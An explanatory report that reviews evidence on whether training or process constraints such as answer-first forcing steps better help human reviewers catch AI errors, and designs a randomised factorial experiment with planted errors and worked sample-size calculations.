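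The result shows that training had left room for improvement, but not that cues work better than training, because every doctor had been trained. Untrained doctors might have gained more from the cues because they had more to learn, or gained less if they didn't know how to respond to a warning. The cues were also a nudge rather than a structural constraint, because they didn't restrict anyone's choices.

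The trials that required doctors to justify antibiotics have a similar gap, since all the clinicians first took a course on the guidelines. In the pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, prescribing for infections that don't need antibiotics fell from 24.7% in the year before the trial to 5.2% during it. The researchers couldn't link that fall to any of the three measures they were testing. The course may have caused much of it, or the clinicians may have been more careful because they knew their prescriptions were being tracked. Without a group that hadn't taken the course, the researchers couldn't separate these two effects. The fall also left few unnecessary prescriptions for the required justifications to prevent.

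### AI literacy and forcing steps

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to either AI literacy instruction or a forcing step, such as answering before they see the AI's answer. Researchers have studied the two separately, with different tasks.

The results for short courses are mixed. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students who had attended a workshop accepted 51.5% of the vague prompts that the researchers suggested for a science task, compared with 79.2% for students who had not. The workshop students also asked follow-up questions twice as often after accepting a vague prompt. The workshop's effect on how well students judged the AI's answers is less clear. Both groups judged answers to clear prompts more accurately than answers to vague ones, and the workshop widened that gap. The researchers interpret this as better judgment, but the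 gap could also have widened because the workshop made students worse at judging answers to vague prompts.

The University of Warwick's *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* describes a less successful lesson. Students accepted incorrect advice about as often as before and rejected more correct advice, so on balance the lesson seems to have made them worse at judging the AI's advice.

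Researchers have compared forcing steps mainly with explanations of the AI's answer. According to *AI Watchdog*, forcing steps reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. Across five experiments with 731 people, explanations helped only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. But explanations are extra information, not training, so comparing them with forcing steps does not show whether forcing steps work better than training. According to *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), forcing steps can make people reject more good advice, and AI literacy courses work only for people with certain characteristics.

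*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) comes closer to the missing experiment, a direct comparison of constraints and training. Some participants had to imagine that their first decision was wrong, a step added to the decision process. Others got feedback on how well their confidence matched their results, such as messages that they tended to be overconfident. This feedback is closer to training, but it addressed only the participants' own judgment. An AI literacy course would also have to teach them where the AI tends to fail.

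### Training and nudges in other fields

There are a few direct comparisons between nudges and what psychologists call boosts, which are attempts to improve people's competence. Franklin, Folke and Ruggeri (2019), in *Optimising nudges and boosts for financial decisions under uncertainty*, gave 1,423 people in the United States and Serbia a series of choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble. In one, they could take $200 or a 25% chance of $910. The gamble is worth more on average:

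0.25 × $910 = $227.50

One group learned to do this calculation and had to get three practice questions right before continuing. A second group was shown the calculated values, a third was told which option most people had chosen, and a fourth got no help. Training and seeing the calculated values both improved choices, but being told the most common choice did not. Training worked when people stood to gain money, and the calculated values worked when they stood to lose it. Training also tended to help most the people who had chosen badly at the start.

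The difference between gains and losses may reflect whether the gamble was worth taking, because it was always the better option in the questions about gains and always the worse one in the questions about losses. Training may have encouraged people to take good risks, while the calculated values may have discouraged them from taking bad ones. In either case, the group given the calculated values had the answer more or less worked out for them, which a review process can't do for a reviewer.

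*Using Serious Games to Increase the Implementation of Trauma Triage Guidelines* (Mohan, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in emergency medicine that compared a training game with the usual education. The trial had no group with alerts, defaults or any other nudge, so it cannot show that training works better than they do. Joseph nevertheless contrasts the trial's success with the limits of alerts and defaults in *You can’t nudge your way out of a clinical judgment problem*, a commentary for the health technology consultancy Nordic.

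In a trial of 800 emergency doctors at American hospitals without a trauma centre, a randomly chosen half played a training game on a tablet for two hours and then for 20 minutes each quarter. Over the following year, doctors who had played failed to transfer 49% of severely injured older patients to a trauma centre, compared with 57% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 7 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 1 to 13. Deaths and readmissions within 30 days did not differ detectably between the groups.

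Mohan and colleagues also measured false alarms, as the share of transferred patients who had only minor injuries. That share would normally have risen if the players had simply become readier to transfer everyone. It was 3 points lower, which could be due to chance, so the game probably made the doctors better at recognising severe injuries. This evidence is stronger than that for most debiasing games because it comes from real patients and a randomised control group.

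The trial also shows why the choice of training matters in any comparison, since a constraint might easily beat the standard course but lose to the game. Before the trial started, 94% of the doctors had completed the standard course in trauma care, yet the control group still missed more than half of the severe cases. Joseph points out that the typical doctor in the trial saw two such patients a year, too few to learn from, and that the game's effect was strongest within 30 days of playing and then faded.

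### What nudges achieve on average

Supporters of changing the process instead of the person can cite research on choice architecture. In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person who got a nudge would do better than about two thirds of those who didn't. Changes to the structure of a decision, such as a new default, had larger effects than changes to the information people saw.

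Later that year, Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published studies tends to be too high. Correcting for this gave an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which could plausibly have been zero. Effects varied widely between studies, so some nudges may work well even if the average one hardly does. The corrected evidence on changes to the structure of a decision was inconclusive.

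Swaryandini and colleagues found that training reduced students' biases by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That is less than the 0.43 estimated for nudges before correcting for publication bias, but more than the 0.04 estimated after correction. Neither comparison is fair, because publication bias may have inflated the training figure too, and most of the nudges had nothing to do with judging whether an answer is right.

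DellaVigna and Linos avoided much of the publication bias by using the records of two large American nudge units, which run trials for government agencies. In 126 trials covering 23 million people, nudges changed behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. They attribute about 70% of that gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the kinds of nudge.

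An organisation can't use averages like these to predict what a particular change will do. In a trial that Joseph describes, 63% of doctors sat down with their patients when there was a chair by the bed, compared with 8% when they had to fetch one. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues argue that researchers should spend less effort on whether an intervention works and more on when and where it does. For AI review, that means testing the remedies on the reviewers and outputs in question.

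### Crossing training with a constraint

An organisation could run the missing experiment itself by randomly assigning reviewers to four groups that get the training, the constraint, both or neither. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) used this kind of design to test a tutorial and explanations of the AI's advice. In the emissions task, the training could be practice on the system's known errors with feedback after each verdict, and the constraint could be requiring reviewers to enter their own figure before they see the AI's.

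Equal cost needs some care, because the group that gets both remedies would normally cost the most. One solution is to give every group the same amount of time and vary only what they do with it:

| Group | Two-hour course | Extra 30 seconds per table |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | On an unrelated subject | To use as they like |
| Training only | On the AI's errors | To use as they like |
| Constraint only | On an unrelated subject | To enter their own figure first |
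| Both | On the AI's errors | To enter their own figure first |

Giving every group the extra time also matters because the constraint could otherwise look better only because it slows reviewers down. Rastogi and colleagues found that people caught more of an AI's errors when they had longer to look. The designers should also include the costs of building the course and the software, which may differ a lot.

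Planted errors would supply the main result, the share of wrong outputs that each group catches. Suppose reviewers without help catch 14%, about the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped, and the organisation wants to be able to detect a rise to 25%. If each reviewer meets one planted error, the number of people needed in each of two groups is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

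n = 7.84 × (0.1204 + 0.1875) / 0.0121 ≈ 200

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, the chance of detecting the rise if it is real, at 80%.

Four groups of 100 would be enough to test both remedies at this size, as long as neither one changes how well the other works. The 200 people with training form one side of the first comparison and the 200 without it form the other, and the same 400 people can be divided again by the constraint. To find out whether the remedies do affect each other, the organisation has to estimate the interaction:

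interaction = (both − constraint only) − (training only − neither)

If each remedy alone raises the catch rate to 25% and the two together also reach only 25%, the interaction is (25 − 25) − (25 − 14) = −11 points. In that case the organisation could save money by choosing one. But the estimate combines the uncertainty of four groups, so detecting it takes many more people:

| Question | Catch rates | People per group | People in total |
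|---|---|---|---|
| Does a remedy work? | 14% and 25% | 200 | 400 |
| Does one remedy make the other redundant? | 14%, 25%, 25% and 25% | about 440 | about 1,770 |
| Is one remedy better than the other? | 20% and 25% | about 1,090 | about 2,180 |

Detecting an interaction as large as the effect of one remedy therefore takes about four times the total sample. The last row may be the most discouraging, because if both remedies work, the difference between them will probably be smaller than the effect of either. Showing which one is better can then take more people than showing that both are better than nothing. If an experiment with 50 people in each group finds no difference between training and a constraint, that is only weak evidence that they work equally well.

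Few organisations have 2,000 reviewers, but they can plant more errors for each one. With *m* planted errors per reviewer, the number of people falls to:

people needed = n × [1 + (m − 1) × r] / m

The *r* measures how alike one reviewer's results are, from 0 if each verdict is independent to 1 if a reviewer catches either everything or nothing. With ten planted errors and an *r* of 0.2, the multiplier is 0.28, so 56 people per group would be enough instead of 200, and the test for an interaction would need about 500 in total. Reviewers in the same office may pass on what they learned, so it may be better to assign whole teams. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the antibiotic study, assigned whole medical practices. Assigning teams takes more people, because colleagues tend to perform alike.

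The organisation also has to plant correct outputs, because reviewers could raise their catch rate from 14% to 25% just by becoming more suspicious. If their false alarm rate started at 2%, that added suspicion would raise it to about 5%. Detecting that rise takes nearly 600 verdicts on correct outputs in each group, or about three from each of 200 people.

Some reviewers will skip part of the training. In the trauma trial, only 67% of the doctors in the game group completed all four sessions. The organisation should still count everyone in the group it assigned them to, because the conscientious reviewers who finish a course may have been better to begin with. A short quiz on the AI's typical errors would help to explain a disappointing result. *A randomized field experiment comparing nudges and boosts for household electricity conservation* (Paunov, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues, 2026) tested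 what students knew about saving energy as well as how much electricity they used. If reviewers can describe the AI's typical errors but still miss them, they have learned from the course but aren't applying it.

### A follow-up without the constraint

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) list the reversibility of effects among the main differences between nudges and boosts. A nudge changes the surroundings, so its effect may stop when the surroundings change back, whereas a skill learned from a boost should stay with the person. *The Effects of Nudges* describes an experiment that tested this with a default. The form preselected a longer questionnaire for some participants on the first day but not on the second, so the researchers could see whether they still chose it. Fasolo and colleagues think the benefits of choice architecture are very unlikely to carry over to other decisions.

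A test of reviewers should therefore include a second round of planted errors about three months later, with the constraint switched off. If the "constraint only" group then catches no more errors than the group that had neither remedy, the constraint works only while it is in place. Clinicians who had to justify antibiotics lost most of their improvement once the requirement ended. If the "constraint only" group still does better, answering first may have taught people to read the tables properly, and the organisation could perhaps use it as training.

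Switching the constraint off for everyone would bias the comparison against it, though, since an organisation that found it useful would presumably keep it. Half of the reviewers with the constraint should keep using it in the second round. Half of the trained reviewers could likewise get a 20-minute refresher. The new planted errors should include some kinds the course never mentioned.
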